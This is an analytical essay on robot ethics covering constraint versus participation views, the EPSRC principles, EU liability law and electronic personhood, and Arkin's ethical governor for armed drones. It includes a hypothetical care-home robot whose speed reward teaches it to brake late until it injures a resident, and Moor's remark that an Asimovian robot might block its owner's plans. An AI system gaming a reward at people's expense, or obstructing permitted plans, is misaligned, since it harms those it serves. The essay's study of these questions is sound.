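# Robot ethics as constraint: fitting robots to existing moral rules, and the case for treating them as social participants

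## What the two sides claim about robots and moral rules

Robot ethics is the branch of applied ethics concerned with how people should build and use robots, how robots should behave, and what people owe them, if anything. The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), where it names artificial workers; the Czech *robota* means roughly forced labour. Researchers now usually define a robot as a machine with a body that performs some task, using sensors to take in information about its surroundings and actuators to respond (Nyholm, 2023, *Social Robots and Society*). This definition includes robot vacuum cleaners. A social robot is a physical robot designed to interact with people as a partner through speech, gesture, expression or touch. It need not look human, and one of the best known looks like a baby seal.

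Much of the field takes the constraint view, that people should fit robots into an existing system of moral values by limiting their design or behaviour. Opponents hold the participation view, that social robots take part in human relations, so people must work out, within those relations, some of the norms for living with robots.

The familiar picture of robots constrained by moral rules comes from Isaac Asimov's fiction, in which every robot has three laws built into its brain. A robot must never injure a human being or stand by while one comes to harm. It must obey human orders unless that would break the first law, and it must protect its own existence unless that would break either of the others. These laws don't work well even in fiction. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, Moor points out that a robot that took the first law seriously might roam the world preventing harm, or block its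 owner's plans because most plans carry some risk.

### What "robot ethics" covers

In *What Should We Want From a Robot Ethic?*, Asaro separates at least three meanings of "robot ethics": the ethical system built into a robot, the ethics of the people who design and use robots, and the ethics of how people treat robots. An engineer who writes a forbidden zone into a delivery robot's software is working on built-in ethics. A hospital deciding whether to buy the robot faces a question about use, and a parent who tells a child to stop kicking it raises one about treatment. Asaro wants one framework for all three, because a robot and its makers, owners and users form a single "socio-technical system", and the underlying problem is how to distribute responsibility across it. He still puts preventing harm first and thinks the unclear moral status of robots can wait.

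Machine ethics is the attempt to build moral rules or moral reasoning into machines. Its standard classification, Moor's, sorts machines by how ethics enters into them. An *ethical impact agent* is any machine whose operation has good or bad consequences. Moor's examples include a watch that helps its owner get to appointments on time and the robot camel jockeys of Qatar, which reduced the need to exploit children as riders. An *implicit ethical agent* has safety or reliability designed into it, like a cash machine that pays out the right sum or a cockpit alarm that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. An *explicit ethical agent*, such as one of Asimov's robots in Moor's view, applies ethical principles or information to varied situations and reaches reasonable decisions when these conflict. A *full ethical agent* also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (mental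 states that are about something), and the standard example is a normal adult human.

People who otherwise agree are divided over whether to build implicit or explicit machines. Formosa and Ryan illustrate the difference in *Making Moral Machines*. A kettle with a circuit-breaker is safe by design but has no representation of right and wrong. A driverless car that counts the pedestrians in each lane before an unavoidable crash, and swerves towards the fewer because that maximises total happiness, is applying a crude moral theory. Formosa and Ryan think engineers could build such a car now, but leave open whether they should. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, dispute the usual reasons for giving machines any moral reasoning, and Formosa and Ryan read them as wanting engineers to stop at safety. Moor thinks that stopping there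 is "to be content with too little". They disagree about how much moral reasoning to leave to the machine, but none of them proposes that its dealings with people should help to settle what the values are.

### The argument for constraint

Set out in steps, the constraint view runs roughly as follows.

1. The moral rules that a robot's behaviour should satisfy are already available.
2. A robot cannot be answerable for breaking them.
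3. So the moral task is to make the robot's behaviour fit the rules, and the task falls to people.
4. Limits on a robot's design or on its actions can make its behaviour fit.

If all this holds, robot ethics is mostly a matter of choosing the right limits and making them stick.

The obvious objection to premise 1 is that people disagree about morality. Although Asaro emphasizes preventing harm, he grants that no single moral theory is generally accepted and that only a few norms are. He turns instead to the law. Courts decide questions of responsibility without first resolving the philosophical ones, and they already hold corporations liable, though corporations are not persons in the ordinary sense. Legal requirements will probably also be what first compels engineers to build ethical robots. Formosa and Ryan reply more directly that people broadly agree where it matters, for instance on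 the rules of war and the principles of medical ethics. This seems enough for the argument. A driverless car needs traffic law and a sound design, and Asaro doubts that it needs any ethical theory. Machines that learn their ethics from examples are also consistent with the premise, since the examples record judgements that experts or members of the public have already made. The participation view raises a different difficulty that agreement would not solve, which is that people may have plenty of rules but none made with social robots in mind.

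Premise 2 depends on what counts as a moral agent, a being that can act rightly or wrongly and that others can hold responsible for what it does. The philosopher Kenneth Himma gives a demanding definition, reported in the survey *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020). He holds that a moral agent must be able to choose freely, deliberate about what it ought to do, and understand moral rules and apply them correctly in the central cases. Himma adds that this requires consciousness, which present machines do not seem to have. The simple "Asimovian" robot in Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* falls far short of this definition, because its coded rules compel its decisions, which it cannot justify. When such a machine goes wrong, Moor would call it "causally responsible" and repair or reprogram it.

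Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, whom Tolmeijer and colleagues also report, use a looser vocabulary. They call an agent *accountable* for an event if the agent is its source and the event is open to moral assessment, and *responsible* only if the agent also has the right intentional states. A robot could be accountable in that sense, so premise 2 has to be about responsibility. It also has to be about robots now in prospect. Asaro treats moral agency as a continuum, with children partway along it, and allows that a robot might one day outgrow its designers' responsibility as an adult child outgrows a parent's. But he warns against granting robots moral agency early, because people could then avoid responsibility for what they do through robots. That is a reason to act as if premise 2 were true, whatever philosophers of mind conclude.

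Step 3 looks like the weakest part of the argument. If the rules exist and the robot cannot answer for breaking them, then people must see to the robot's conduct, but it does not follow that nothing else needs moral attention. The step leaves out Asaro's question about how people treat robots. In *The Rights of Machines*, Gunkel makes the same complaint about work on healthcare robots, which he says concentrates on controlling the machine for the sake of human rights and leaves out the machine's own standing. To reach the stronger conclusion, a defender of constraint needs the extra premise that nothing else of moral weight happens between people and robots, which critics deny.

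The doubts about premise 4 are mostly technical. Moor assumes for the sake of argument that no algorithm can tell anyone exactly what to do in every situation, and he thinks the most serious objection to ethical robots is their lack of common-sense knowledge. He answers that people also manage without such an algorithm, and that a robot may do well enough in a limited setting.

"Limits" in this premise can mean limits on makers or limits built into the machine. Limits on makers apply before anyone switches the robot on. A law or professional code forbids certain designs, and a person who ignores it has to answer for that. Such limits are enough for those who regard robots simply as tools, for which people alone answer. A built-in limit works while the machine runs by removing some of the actions it could otherwise take, as when a cash machine blocks withdrawals above the daily maximum. The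 machine cannot decide to break its limit the way a manufacturer can decide to break a rule, but this becomes a problem in an emergency that the designers never thought of, when nobody is present to waive the limit.

### Three senses of "agent"

Much of the dispute is about the word "agent". In its weakest sense, an agent is something that directs its own behaviour. Formosa and Ryan contrast a robot that can only follow one programmed route with a vehicle that drives many routes and responds to its surroundings without anyone controlling it at the time. Both sides accept that some robots are agents in this sense. The constraint view depends on this, since there would be little point in restricting a machine's choices if it made none.

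"Agent" can also mean a moral agent, something answerable for its actions. Defenders of constraint deny that robots are moral agents, and one can hold the participation view without claiming that they are.

Defenders of treating robots as social participants claim that a social robot can be an agent in the sense of a partner in an interaction. The chief proponents of this view are Paul Dumouchel, a Canadian philosopher, and Luisa Damiano, a philosopher of science at the University of Messina. Damiano and Dumouchel (2018), in *Anthropomorphism in Human–Robot Co-evolution*, describe a relation in which neither party can reach its goal unless the two coordinate their actions. They start from ordinary talk about machines, such as when a driver whose car breaks down says "It does it on purpose!" without believing that the car has intentions. According to Damiano and Dumouchel, the driver is recognising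 a change in the car's role. The car used to be a dependable means to the driver's ends, and now its behaviour has to be explained by reference to the car itself.

The example establishes less than they want it to, because a machine can be self-directed without being a partner. When a car will not start, its behavior depends on its own condition, but it is not coordinating anything with its driver. A robot that adjusts its expression to a person's, and so draws a further response, is a much better candidate for a partner.

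A robot can also act as a partner without being answerable for what it does, which gives the constraint view one of its better arguments. Nyholm discusses an imagined case from the computer scientist Yorick Wilks, in which a companion robot gives an elderly woman bad advice about what to wear for the weather and she falls ill. When someone complains, the company points to small print that disclaims all blame. The robot has taken a partner's place in her life, but it cannot do what people may rightly expect of a partner who has let them down. Nyholm sees a choice between revising the idea of moral responsibility to include artificial agents and restricting the roles that robots may fill, and a defender of constraint will want the restriction.

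Machine ethicists add to the confusion, because many of them call their systems "artificial moral agents". Misselhorn, in *Artificial Moral Agents*, describes a sub-discipline of AI that aims to build such agents, which make moral decisions and act on them. The name usually does not contradict premise 2, though it would if taken literally. Formosa and Ryan, for example, use it for systems that make ethical judgements and act on them in new situations without a human directing them at the time, and they focus on machines without consciousness. Such a machine uses moral rules to direct itself, but whether it can be accountable for the result is a separate question. Tolmeijer and colleagues, who classified 48 designs, found "agent" so contentious that they wrote "ethical machine" instead.

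"Mainstream robot ethics" is the critics' name for a group whose members hold different views, and the critics' other terms for what they oppose do not all refer to the same thing either. Damiano and Dumouchel (2020), in *Emotions in Relation*, use "currently dominant" for a narrower attitude, the belief that social robots cheat their users by displaying emotions they lack. Coeckelbergh (2013), in *The Moral Standing of Machines*, reserves "standard" for the idea that a being's moral standing depends on its properties. The critics' charge still has some basis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* divides its themes mainly into AI systems as objects, meaning tools that people make and use, and AI systems as subjects, meaning machines with an ethics of their own, and it places human-robot interaction under objects.

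### Participation and moral standing

The critics argue that people already have social relations with robots, and that an ethics of predetermined norms, fixed before a robot meets the people it will deal with, misses what happens in those relations. Damiano and Dumouchel grant that these relations differ from those among humans, and call them "certainly limited, but genuine". They base their case on affective coordination, the process in which partners' expressions shape each other's readiness to act. A robot can take part in this process without feeling anything, so its lack of feelings does not show that the relation is a fraud. They also argue that judging all social robots at once cannot separate good projects from bad ones. They therefore want an ethics that will "discover new rules as needed", which they call synthetic ethics and pursue case by case, by building robots and studying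 how people live with them. They do not dismiss the aim of controlling how robots behave, but they object to treating it as the whole subject.

A defender of constraint can fairly reply that discovering a rule requires some way of telling good rules from bad ones, and that Damiano and Dumouchel use familiar values to do this. They ask for robots that strengthen the bonds between people, support those with special needs and contribute to human flourishing, and people held those values before there were robots. If this reply is right, premise 1 holds for general values and can fail only for particular rules. The two sides then disagree less than their rhetoric suggests, though the disagreement still matters to anyone who has to write those rules.

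The critics also disagree among themselves about whether a robot can be a moral patient, a being that others can wrong and to which they owe consideration for its own sake. Dumouchel argues only for treating robots as social participants. In *Conversation with Paul Dumouchel* (2025), he told Huby and Ervas that robots have no emotions, that he finds debates about robot rights "meaningless", and that these debates often serve to avoid more pressing political problems. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel treat moral standing as the central question. They hold that it depends on how a being figures in people's relations, not only on what the being is like inside. This is a claim about how to decide whether a being has standing, and it does not by itself give standing to any existing robot.

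Damiano and Dumouchel's joint work does not consistently keep to the modest claim that robots are partners. Their 2018 article discusses sex robots designed to let users act out rape, and describes such an act as "the violation of an agent", which sounds like a wrong done to the robot. This shows how easily describing robots as partners can lead to describing them as moral patients, beings that can be wronged. The article's note on contributions assigns the passage to Damiano, so it need not conflict with what Dumouchel said seven years later.

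In *Living with Robots*, a review of Dumouchel and Damiano's 2017 book of the same name, DeLancey (2018) objects to the book's claim that an emotion exists between interacting agents and not inside one of them. DeLancey argues that a dog's emotions are enough for people to owe it some moral respect. On the book's account, a dog that has an emotion is just one party to such a relation. But Dumouchel and Damiano compare life with emotional robots to life with a pet or to a child's life with a stuffed toy. That makes the toy a party as well, so people would owe it respect too. DeLancey considers this absurd and concludes that inner states matter.

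The objection is serious for anyone who derives moral standing from the relation alone. Dumouchel can avoid it by denying that taking part in an emotional exchange earns a being any respect, and by basing the dog's claim to respect on something else. DeLancey allows that there are other reasons to respect a dog. But any rules that emerge from living with robots would then cover only what people owe one another and themselves when a robot is present.

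## British principles and European law on robots as products

In September 2010 two British research councils invited people from technology, industry, law, the arts and the social sciences to a retreat on robotics. The group drafted five Principles of Robotics, which one of the councils, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), put online in 2011. *Principles of robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2017) reprints them with the group's commentary. The principles limit the people who make, sell and use robots, and give robots no duties. One of the drafters, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, later defended them. *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* (Bryson, 2016) gives each principle a short name.

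| Principle | What it asks for | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Killing | Nobody should design a robot solely or mainly to kill or harm people, except for national security | Designers and manufacturers |
| Compliance | Robots should comply, as far as practicable, with existing law and fundamental rights, including privacy | Designers, owners and users |
| Commoditisation | Robots are products, and the design process should assure their safety and security | Manufacturers and standards bodies |
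| Transparency | Nobody should design a robot deceptively so as to exploit vulnerable users, who should be able to see that it is a machine | Designers and manufacturers |
| Legal responsibility | It should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot | Owners, manufacturers and whoever keeps the records |

The group offered these principles as a basis for discussion, not law, though the British standard on ethical robot design, BS 8611, incorporates them. The commentary explains what they would mean in practice. A care robot might usefully record a frail person day and night and send the data to a hospital. Its designers would have to weigh that benefit against the person's privacy and right to refuse treatment, and might fit an off switch and limit how long the data is kept. A parent who buys a robot playmate would have to supervise the child using it. An earlier draft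 allowed owners to build "self-defence" into a robot, against thieves for example, but the group removed this.

The group modelled legal responsibility for robots on the British car register, which lists a keeper for every car, whereas nobody had to register as the owner of a dog or cat. An injured person would know whom to approach first, but the registered person would not always bear the whole cost of an accident. A designer and a user may share the fault when bad design and the user's own modifications combine to cause it.

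### Why the duties fall on people

Boden and colleagues give practical reasons for not addressing rules to robots. A robot cannot know all the ways a person might come to harm, and even people get confused about what an order means. These difficulties count mainly against Asimov's laws, and a narrower set of rules might avoid them. The group also objects more generally that such laws treat robots as if they were people, when the humans who design and use robots "must be the actual subjects of any law".

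Bryson explains how the drafters rewrote Asimov's laws on this basis. A robot cannot be responsible for killing, so the ban on harming humans became a ban on making robots as weapons. Obeying an order implies moral agency, so the law of obedience became a requirement that people design and operate robots lawfully. Robots have no selves to protect, so the law of self-protection became one protecting the public from badly made robots.

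For political reasons, the research council also wanted to reassure the British public, which it feared would reject robots as it had rejected genetically modified food. The academics themselves added the statement that robots are not responsible parties. According to Bryson, they agreed almost unanimously that the greatest moral hazard of robots was their charisma and people's eagerness to identify with them. A company or government could exploit this by blaming a robot for harm that the company or government had caused. Someone who thinks that machines might one day be moral agents can still want to rule out that excuse now, much as Asaro does when he warns against granting robots moral agency early.

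### Bryson's argument for owning robots

Bryson had argued before the retreat that people should treat robots as tools. In *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), she holds that people should build, market and legally treat robots as slaves, by which she means "servants you own". She has since said in *The Robot Uprising*, an episode of the podcast *Imaginary Worlds*, that she regrets the title, because readers took her to mean that robots could be human and that people should treat them badly anyway. Her argument has four premises.

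1. Having servants is good and useful, provided that it dehumanises no one.
2. A robot need not be a person to do a servant's work.
3. People may rightly own robots, and it is natural that they should.
4. Nobody should encourage or allow owners to believe that a robot is a person.

Premise 1 is easy to accept because of its proviso. Bryson cites a study of British villages between 1574 and 1821 in which about 30% of households had servants, at a time when cooking and cleaning for a family could take two people twelve hours a day. But human servants have their own goals, which they deserve to pursue.

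Bryson supports premise 2 by pointing out that people determine a robot's goals, either directly or by deciding how it will learn. A robot will not mind failing at a task unless someone programs it to find failure distressing. An engineer can also make it detect and report rough treatment without making it suffer. The premise requires only that some robots be like this, and present ones seem to be. This reasoning does not show that every possible robot would be.

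Premise 3 is harder to defend on Bryson's first ground, that robots exist only because people decided to make them, since parents also decide to have children but do not own them. A better ground is that owning a robot wrongs nobody if the robot has no interests that ownership could damage. The premise then depends on what engineers build, which Bryson accepts. She holds that builders have a duty to make only robots to which their owners owe nothing. She says they should back up a robot's memory continuously and mass-produce its body, so that nobody would hesitate to save a person rather than a robot from a burning building. In her 2016 defence she argues more directly that nobody should build a robot that is a person, because people own robots and owning a person is wrong.

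Premise 4 concerns the harms of getting this wrong. One is that people might give machines time and affection they would otherwise give each other. Bryson concedes that isolated elderly people are healthier with a dog, and that strong attachment to a robot may sometimes do good, so this part of the case depends on evidence about particular users. The other harm is lost responsibility, which she illustrates with an unstaffed railway station early on a Sunday. When the train fails to stop, nobody is there to apologise or arrange a taxi to the airport, and the railway company has in effect reduced its obligations to what a ticket machine can do. An army that could blame its robots would escape responsibility for much worse. The loss of responsibility seems to me the stronger support for the premise, because it does not depend on whether users are lonely.

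Together, the premises support owning robots and being candid about what they are. They do not show that a robot must be a slave rather than a companion, unless only persons can be companions.

### Prescott's objection and the reply

Tony Prescott is a roboticist at the University of Sheffield and a director of a company that develops companion robots. In *Robots are not just tools* (2017), he agrees that robots are tools, but objects that the EPSRC group slipped from "tools" to "just tools", which excludes robots from every other category. He sees no reason why a robot could not be both a tool and a companion, as a guide dog arguably is already. By a companion he means something with which a person has a reciprocal relationship and an emotional bond.

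Prescott also distinguishes what robots are from how people see them. The principles cover the case in which robots are just tools and people see them that way unless a deceptive design misleads them. But people may respond to a robot as more than a tool even when it is obviously a machine. In a 1944 experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, viewers of an animation described moving geometric shapes as living beings, mostly people. Prescott adds that robots might one day have capacities such as suffering. People who still saw such robots as tools could make them suffer without realising it. If people recognised these capacities, they would have to work out how to live alongside a new kind of being.

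Bryson answered such objections at a 2016 workshop in Sheffield, for which Prescott had written the first version of his paper. Some roboticists argue that a companion robot has to deceive people in order to comfort them. Bryson replied that experiments should settle whether deception is necessary, and that it seems unlikely to be, given how attached people become to fictional characters. Others complain that the principles deny that robots could ever be more than ordinary machines. She replied that people still make the artefact, whatever it can do, and that if AI did change what a machine can be, its makers could comply by telling users so. The principles advise on how to bring robots under the law and do not settle what is possible. It may be possible to build a robot that suffers, but in her view that would be as unethical as putting faulty brakes on a car.

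The point about fictional characters supports Prescott's position as much as Bryson's. If people can become attached to a robot while knowing exactly what it is, transparency does not settle the ethical questions about attachment. The comparison with brakes is a better reply, but a mechanic can test brakes, and there is no agreed test for suffering in a machine. Builders may therefore not know whether they have met their duty. But Prescott does little to weaken the claim about responsibility. He lists it among the statements he finds too simple, but his arguments concern emotion, intelligence and suffering, and none shows that a robot could be responsible for an accident.

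The workshop ended with a unanimous call to amend the principles through "a thorough and inclusive process". Prescott and Szollosy (2017), in *Ethical principles of robotics*, report a heated argument among the participants over whether robots are ever more than tools, and connect it to the controversy that the European Parliament started the following year.

### The proposal for electronic persons

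On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to propose rules on civil liability for robots. The Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) lists six legal solutions for the Commission to study. Most involve insurance, compensation funds or registration. The last is a special legal status, for the more distant future, that would make at least the most advanced robots "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The Parliament thought this status might also suit robots that make autonomous decisions or deal independently with third parties.

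A legal person is anything that can hold legal rights and duties, such as by owning property or being a defendant in court. It need not be human; companies, for example, are legal persons. No robot was given this status by the resolution, in which the Parliament said that for the present responsibility "must lie with a human and not a robot".

The Parliament wanted to close what philosophers and lawyers call a responsibility gap, in which a learning machine causes harm and no person seems answerable for it. Ordinary liability law applies to people who could have foreseen and avoided the harm. A robot that keeps learning after its sale may do something that neither its designer nor its owner foresaw. An article on Robohub describes another difficulty, the "problem of many hands", in which the code may come from so many sources that a victim cannot tell whom to sue.

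When a robot harms someone, someone has to compensate the victim, and someone has to answer for what happened by explaining it and putting it right. Money set aside for a robot could help with compensation, but the robot could not answer for the harm in this sense.

### One accident, with and without robot personality

Suppose a care home buys a robot to carry meals along its corridors. The robot's software rewards short delivery times and keeps learning after the sale. Because residents step aside when the robot approaches, it learns over several months to brake later. One evening, a resident who is hard of hearing does not move. The robot knocks her down, she breaks a hip, and her losses come to €60,000.

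Without legal personality for robots, the resident's lawyer has to find a person or company to sue. The care home followed the manual and had no warning of the danger, so negligence is hard to show. The manufacturer had tested the robot with people who stood still, and it stopped in time. Under the EU's 1985 Product Liability Directive, the resident does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. But she must prove that the robot was defective and that the defect caused her fall, using evidence from software she cannot easily inspect. The manufacturer can also argue that the defect probably did not exist when it put the robot on the market, because the robot learned to brake late only afterwards. If the court accepts this, she may recover nothing.

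Her best answer is that the defect was there from the start, because the manufacturer chose to reward speed and set no minimum braking distance. Nobody foresaw this particular collision, but those choices determined what the robot could learn. Much of the apparent gap disappears once the court considers them.

If the robot had legal personality, she could sue it. Suppose the law gives it a fund of €40,000, to which the manufacturer and the care home have contributed, and she needs to prove only that the robot caused her injury. She then recovers €40,000 without establishing who was at fault. Whether she can recover the remaining €20,000 depends on whether the law also allows her to sue the manufacturer and the care home. If it does not, their contributions to the fund protect them from further liability, and she bears the rest of the loss. The robot cannot explain or apologise, and other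 robots of the same model will learn the same habit unless a person changes the software.

Compulsory insurance, which is also on the Parliament's list, could compensate the resident just as easily without making the robot a legal person. If the law made the owner or manufacturer strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of fault, their insurer would pay her and could then pursue anyone else who was to blame.

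### The open letter and what became of the idea

In April 2018, 156 experts from 14 European countries opposed electronic personality in an open letter to the Commission. The French law professor Nathalie Nevejans led the effort. RENFORCE Blog's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018), written by a signatory, reports that the letter had 257 signatures by early June.

The signatories denied that it was impossible to hold people liable for what learning robots do. They thought the Parliament's view of robots was, in words quoted by Euronews (2018), "distorted by science fiction and a few recent sensational press announcements". They also argued that no existing model of legal personality fits. If robots were persons as humans are, they might acquire rights that conflict with human rights. If they were persons as companies are, humans would have to represent and direct them.

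The signatories also worried that legal personhood would let manufacturers avoid responsibility. *Europe divided over robot ‘personhood’* (Delcker, 2018) quotes Nevejans as saying it would "erase the responsibility of manufacturers". Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who also signed, called the proposal "a slimy way of manufacturers getting out of their responsibility". Mady Delvaux, the member of the Parliament behind the original report, replied that the aim was to ensure that a robot remained a machine with a human backing it. She was not certain that electronic personality was a good idea and mainly wanted a public debate, but she thought existing liability law was inadequate.

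The objection about human rights does not apply to most supporters of the proposal, since they had companies in mind. The objection about manufacturers is more serious, but the care-home case suggests that personhood is the wrong feature to object to. Manufacturers escape liability when the law caps what a victim can recover and blocks other claims. The Parliament had listed limited liability for those who pay into a fund as a separate option, and that could protect manufacturers without making any robot a person.

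The Commission never proposed electronic personality. It left the idea out of its April 2018 AI strategy, and an expert group it appointed concluded in 2019 that robots did not need legal personality for liability purposes. The Parliament reached the same conclusion about AI systems in October 2020. The signatories had also held that the EU's existing civil law was sufficient, but the EU has since rewritten its product liability rules, so Delvaux has proved closer to the truth on this point.

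### EU law in December 2026

As of early December 2026, EU law treats robots as products, and the main liability rules are about to change. The new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and member states have until that date to write it into national law. The 1985 directive will still govern products already on the market.

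The new directive would considerably improve the injured resident's position, giving her a good chance of recovering the full €60,000 from the manufacturer. Software counts as a product under the directive, and a court judging whether a robot is defective must consider the effects of its ability to keep learning. A manufacturer cannot avoid liability by arguing that the defect arose after the sale if it came from software still within the manufacturer's control. The court can also order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity still makes her case excessively difficult to prove, she may need to show only that a defect, or its causal link to her injury, is likely for the court to presume it.

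Some of the gap remains, because a manufacturer can still avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, unless the member state has removed that defence. The defence would be weak here, since engineers know that a system rewarded for speed may sacrifice safety margins. The directive also does not cover a care home that merely uses a robot carelessly. Such claims fall under national law, and in 2025 the Commission abandoned a proposed directive that would have made fault-based claims involving AI easier to prove.

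Other EU laws regulate what manufacturers do before anyone gets hurt. The Machinery Regulation of 2023 is due to replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Manufacturers will have to ensure that a machine that learns stays within its defined task and range of movement. An independent body will have to assess safety components whose behaviour changes through machine learning.

The AI Act came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Since February 2025 it has been illegal to sell or use AI that exploits people's age or disability to distort their behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. This ban is close to the EPSRC principle of transparency. Since August 2026 providers have also had to design AI systems so that people know they are dealing with one, unless this is obvious. High-risk systems carry heavier duties, including risk management, record-keeping and human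 oversight. For AI that serves as a safety component in a regulated product, these duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2027, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed allowing a delay until 2 August 2028, so on either timetable they do not yet apply to a robot that a care home buys in December 2026.

All these duties fall on manufacturers, importers, sellers and users, as the EPSRC group wanted. The group's idea of a register has made less progress. Most drone operators in the EU have to register, but no general register names a responsible person for every robot.

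### Can a social participant be a product?

People can remain responsible for robots while accepting that robots take part in social life. The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers, where relevant, to adapt learning machines so that they respond appropriately to people, for instance through words, gestures or facial expressions, and communicate what they are going to do and why. A robot that meets these requirements acts as a partner in an interaction, and its manufacturer is responsible if it does so badly.

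Coeckelbergh is one of the main critics of the constraint view, but he is willing to call social robots tools. In *(Technical) Autonomy as Concept in Robot Ethics*, Funk and Coeckelbergh (2020) argue that engineers use "autonomy" to describe how much a system does without human control, whereas in human life the word has a normative meaning connected with freedom. A robot can have considerable technical autonomy without being free or responsible. Funk and Coeckelbergh still think social robots affect how people communicate with one another, so in their view a tool can have a social role.

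Research on human-robot interaction gives a further reason to keep the two questions apart. *Ethics of Corporeal, Co-present Robots as Agents of Influence* (Moon, Rismani and Van der Loos, 2021) reviews experiments in which people went along with a group of robots' answers against their own judgement, especially when the task was ambiguous. In another experiment, people unconsciously matched their arm movements to the rhythm of a robot arm that had no social features. Moon and colleagues imagine factory managers secretly speeding up robots so that the workers beside them speed up too and get injured, although they know of no real case. The robots' influence on the workers would not excuse the managers, because the managers would have caused the injuries through it.

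Bryson could reply that people who see a robot as a partner will blame it whatever the law says. The example of dogs gives some reason to doubt this, since families treat them as companions and still expect the owner to pay when one bites a visitor. The comparison is imperfect, because no company designs a dog and then profits from shifting the blame onto it. But this is a reason to stop companies from presenting robots as culpable, which can be done while acknowledging that some people have relationships with robots.

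Seeing the robot as a participant would even help to establish who was responsible for the care-home accident. An investigator who examined only the machine would find that its brakes worked. The accident happened because the residents' courtesy in stepping aside had taught the robot to brake late, and because the manufacturer had decided to let it learn from them without a limit. A court can make the manufacturer pay for the broken hip, but the residents and staff are probably better placed than the people who drafted the product rules to decide whether residents should have to step aside for a robot in their own home.

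## Arkin's ethical governor for military robots

The EPSRC principle against designing robots to kill has an exception for national security, and Ronald Arkin's work falls within it. Between 2007 and 2009, Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed a way to make armed robots obey the laws of war. In his design, software placed between the robot's action-selecting program and its weapons blocks any attack that would break the rules.

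The US Army funded the research. Communications of the ACM reports that Arkin received a three-year grant of $300,000, with one year each for surveying opinion, designing the system and building a prototype. He did not know whether the Pentagon would use the system. His 2007 report, whose abstract appears in FoAM's *robot ethics*, recommends four components. The first suppresses unethical actions after the robot has generated them, and the second builds ethical limits into its behaviour from the start. The third uses "affective functions", machine counterparts of emotions, to adjust the robot's conduct after it acts unethically. The fourth advises operators about who is responsible for deploying the robot.

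The ethical governor is the component that suppresses actions. Arkin named it after the mechanical governor James Watt used to keep steam engines within safe limits.

### How the governor works

The governor uses two kinds of rule. Prohibitions, such as the ban on attacking hospitals, forbid lethal force in certain circumstances and usually come from the laws of war. Obligations require lethal force and come from the rules of engagement, the orders that tell troops on a particular mission when they may or must fire. Each rule has a logical form that a computer can evaluate. For example, the rule protecting cultural property applies when the robot has identified a target and the target is close to a cultural landmark.

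When the robot's controller generates an attack, the software goes through these steps.

1. It turns sensor readings and mission data into statements such as "the target is within the kill zone".
2. It checks the statements against every active prohibition. If any prohibition applies, it blocks the attack.
3. It checks them against the active obligations. If none applies, it also blocks the attack.
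4. It looks for a weapon and a firing position that keep the expected harm in proportion to the target's military importance.

In simplified notation, the governor permits a lethal action ρ if and only if

R ∧ (λ ≥ τ) ∧ (∀f ∈ F: ¬f(ρ)) ∧ (∃o ∈ O: o(ρ)) ∧ P(ρ)

The preconditions, R, hold when someone has authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it, and there is a military need. λ is the robot's certainty about what the target is, and τ is the threshold the operators set before the mission. F is the set of active prohibitions, all of which must be false of the action. O is the set of active obligations, at least one of which must be true of the action. P means that the proportionality search has succeeded. If any part of the condition fails, the governor replaces the attack with something non-lethal and reports the reason, so that the robot or its commander can plan again.

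The robot therefore holds its fire unless it has a positive reason to shoot, which is stricter than a list of prohibitions alone. But it may still kill people whom the law protects if a programmer leaves out a prohibition, whereas a missing obligation only makes it fail to attack something its commanders wanted it to attack.

### A convoy beside a hospital

Arkin and his colleagues tested the governor on a simulated drone carrying four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound GBU-12 bombs. In one scenario, the drone finds an enemy convoy inside a kill zone. A hospital is to the west of the convoy, a crowded apartment building to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. The controller generates an attack.

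None of the prohibitions applies to the convoy itself. The rules of engagement include an obligation to engage enemy convoys, so the attack passes that check too. The governor then starts the proportionality search with the most effective weapon. Against a small convoy this is the GBU-12, which the team assigned a 90% chance of success and a 2,000-foot radius within which it might harm civilians.

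The software tries different positions for releasing the bomb. It rejects any that would damage the hospital, which is prohibited. It checks damage to the apartment building against a table that sets the acceptable collateral damage for each level of military necessity, from 1 to 5. The convoy is at level 2, which allows only low collateral damage, so the software also rejects positions that would damage the apartments. It finds a position that spares both buildings but may kill the people in the taxi. The table allows this, so the drone may drop the bomb.

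The result depends heavily on the order of the search. The software starts with the most effective weapon and searches for its least harmful position, turning to a weaker weapon only if no position is acceptable. It never compares the bomb with the Hellfire. The team assigned the Hellfire a 20% chance of success and a radius of only 20 feet, and it would probably have spared the taxi. If each of the four missiles had an independent 20% chance, firing all four would have had about a 59% chance of destroying the convoy.

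When the programmers chose to start the search with the most effective weapon, they had in effect already decided that the extra chance of success was worth the lives of the people in the taxi. That decision fits poorly with the philosopher Michael Walzer's principle of double intention, on which they based the search. Walzer holds that attackers must try to reduce the harm they foresee to civilians, even if this requires some sacrifice on their own part. Accepting a lower chance of success seems to be such a sacrifice. The team could easily change the order of the search, but someone would still have to decide how much military success to give up for each civilian life.

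### What the simulations tested

The prototype ran in MissionLab, a program for planning and simulating robot missions. To test the governor, the team set the drone's controller to attack every enemy target it identified. In a second scenario, the drone finds enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery, and the governor blocks the attack because a cemetery counts as a cultural landmark. That rule depends only on the place, so it would not have protected the soldiers or the other mourners if the burial had been in an open field.

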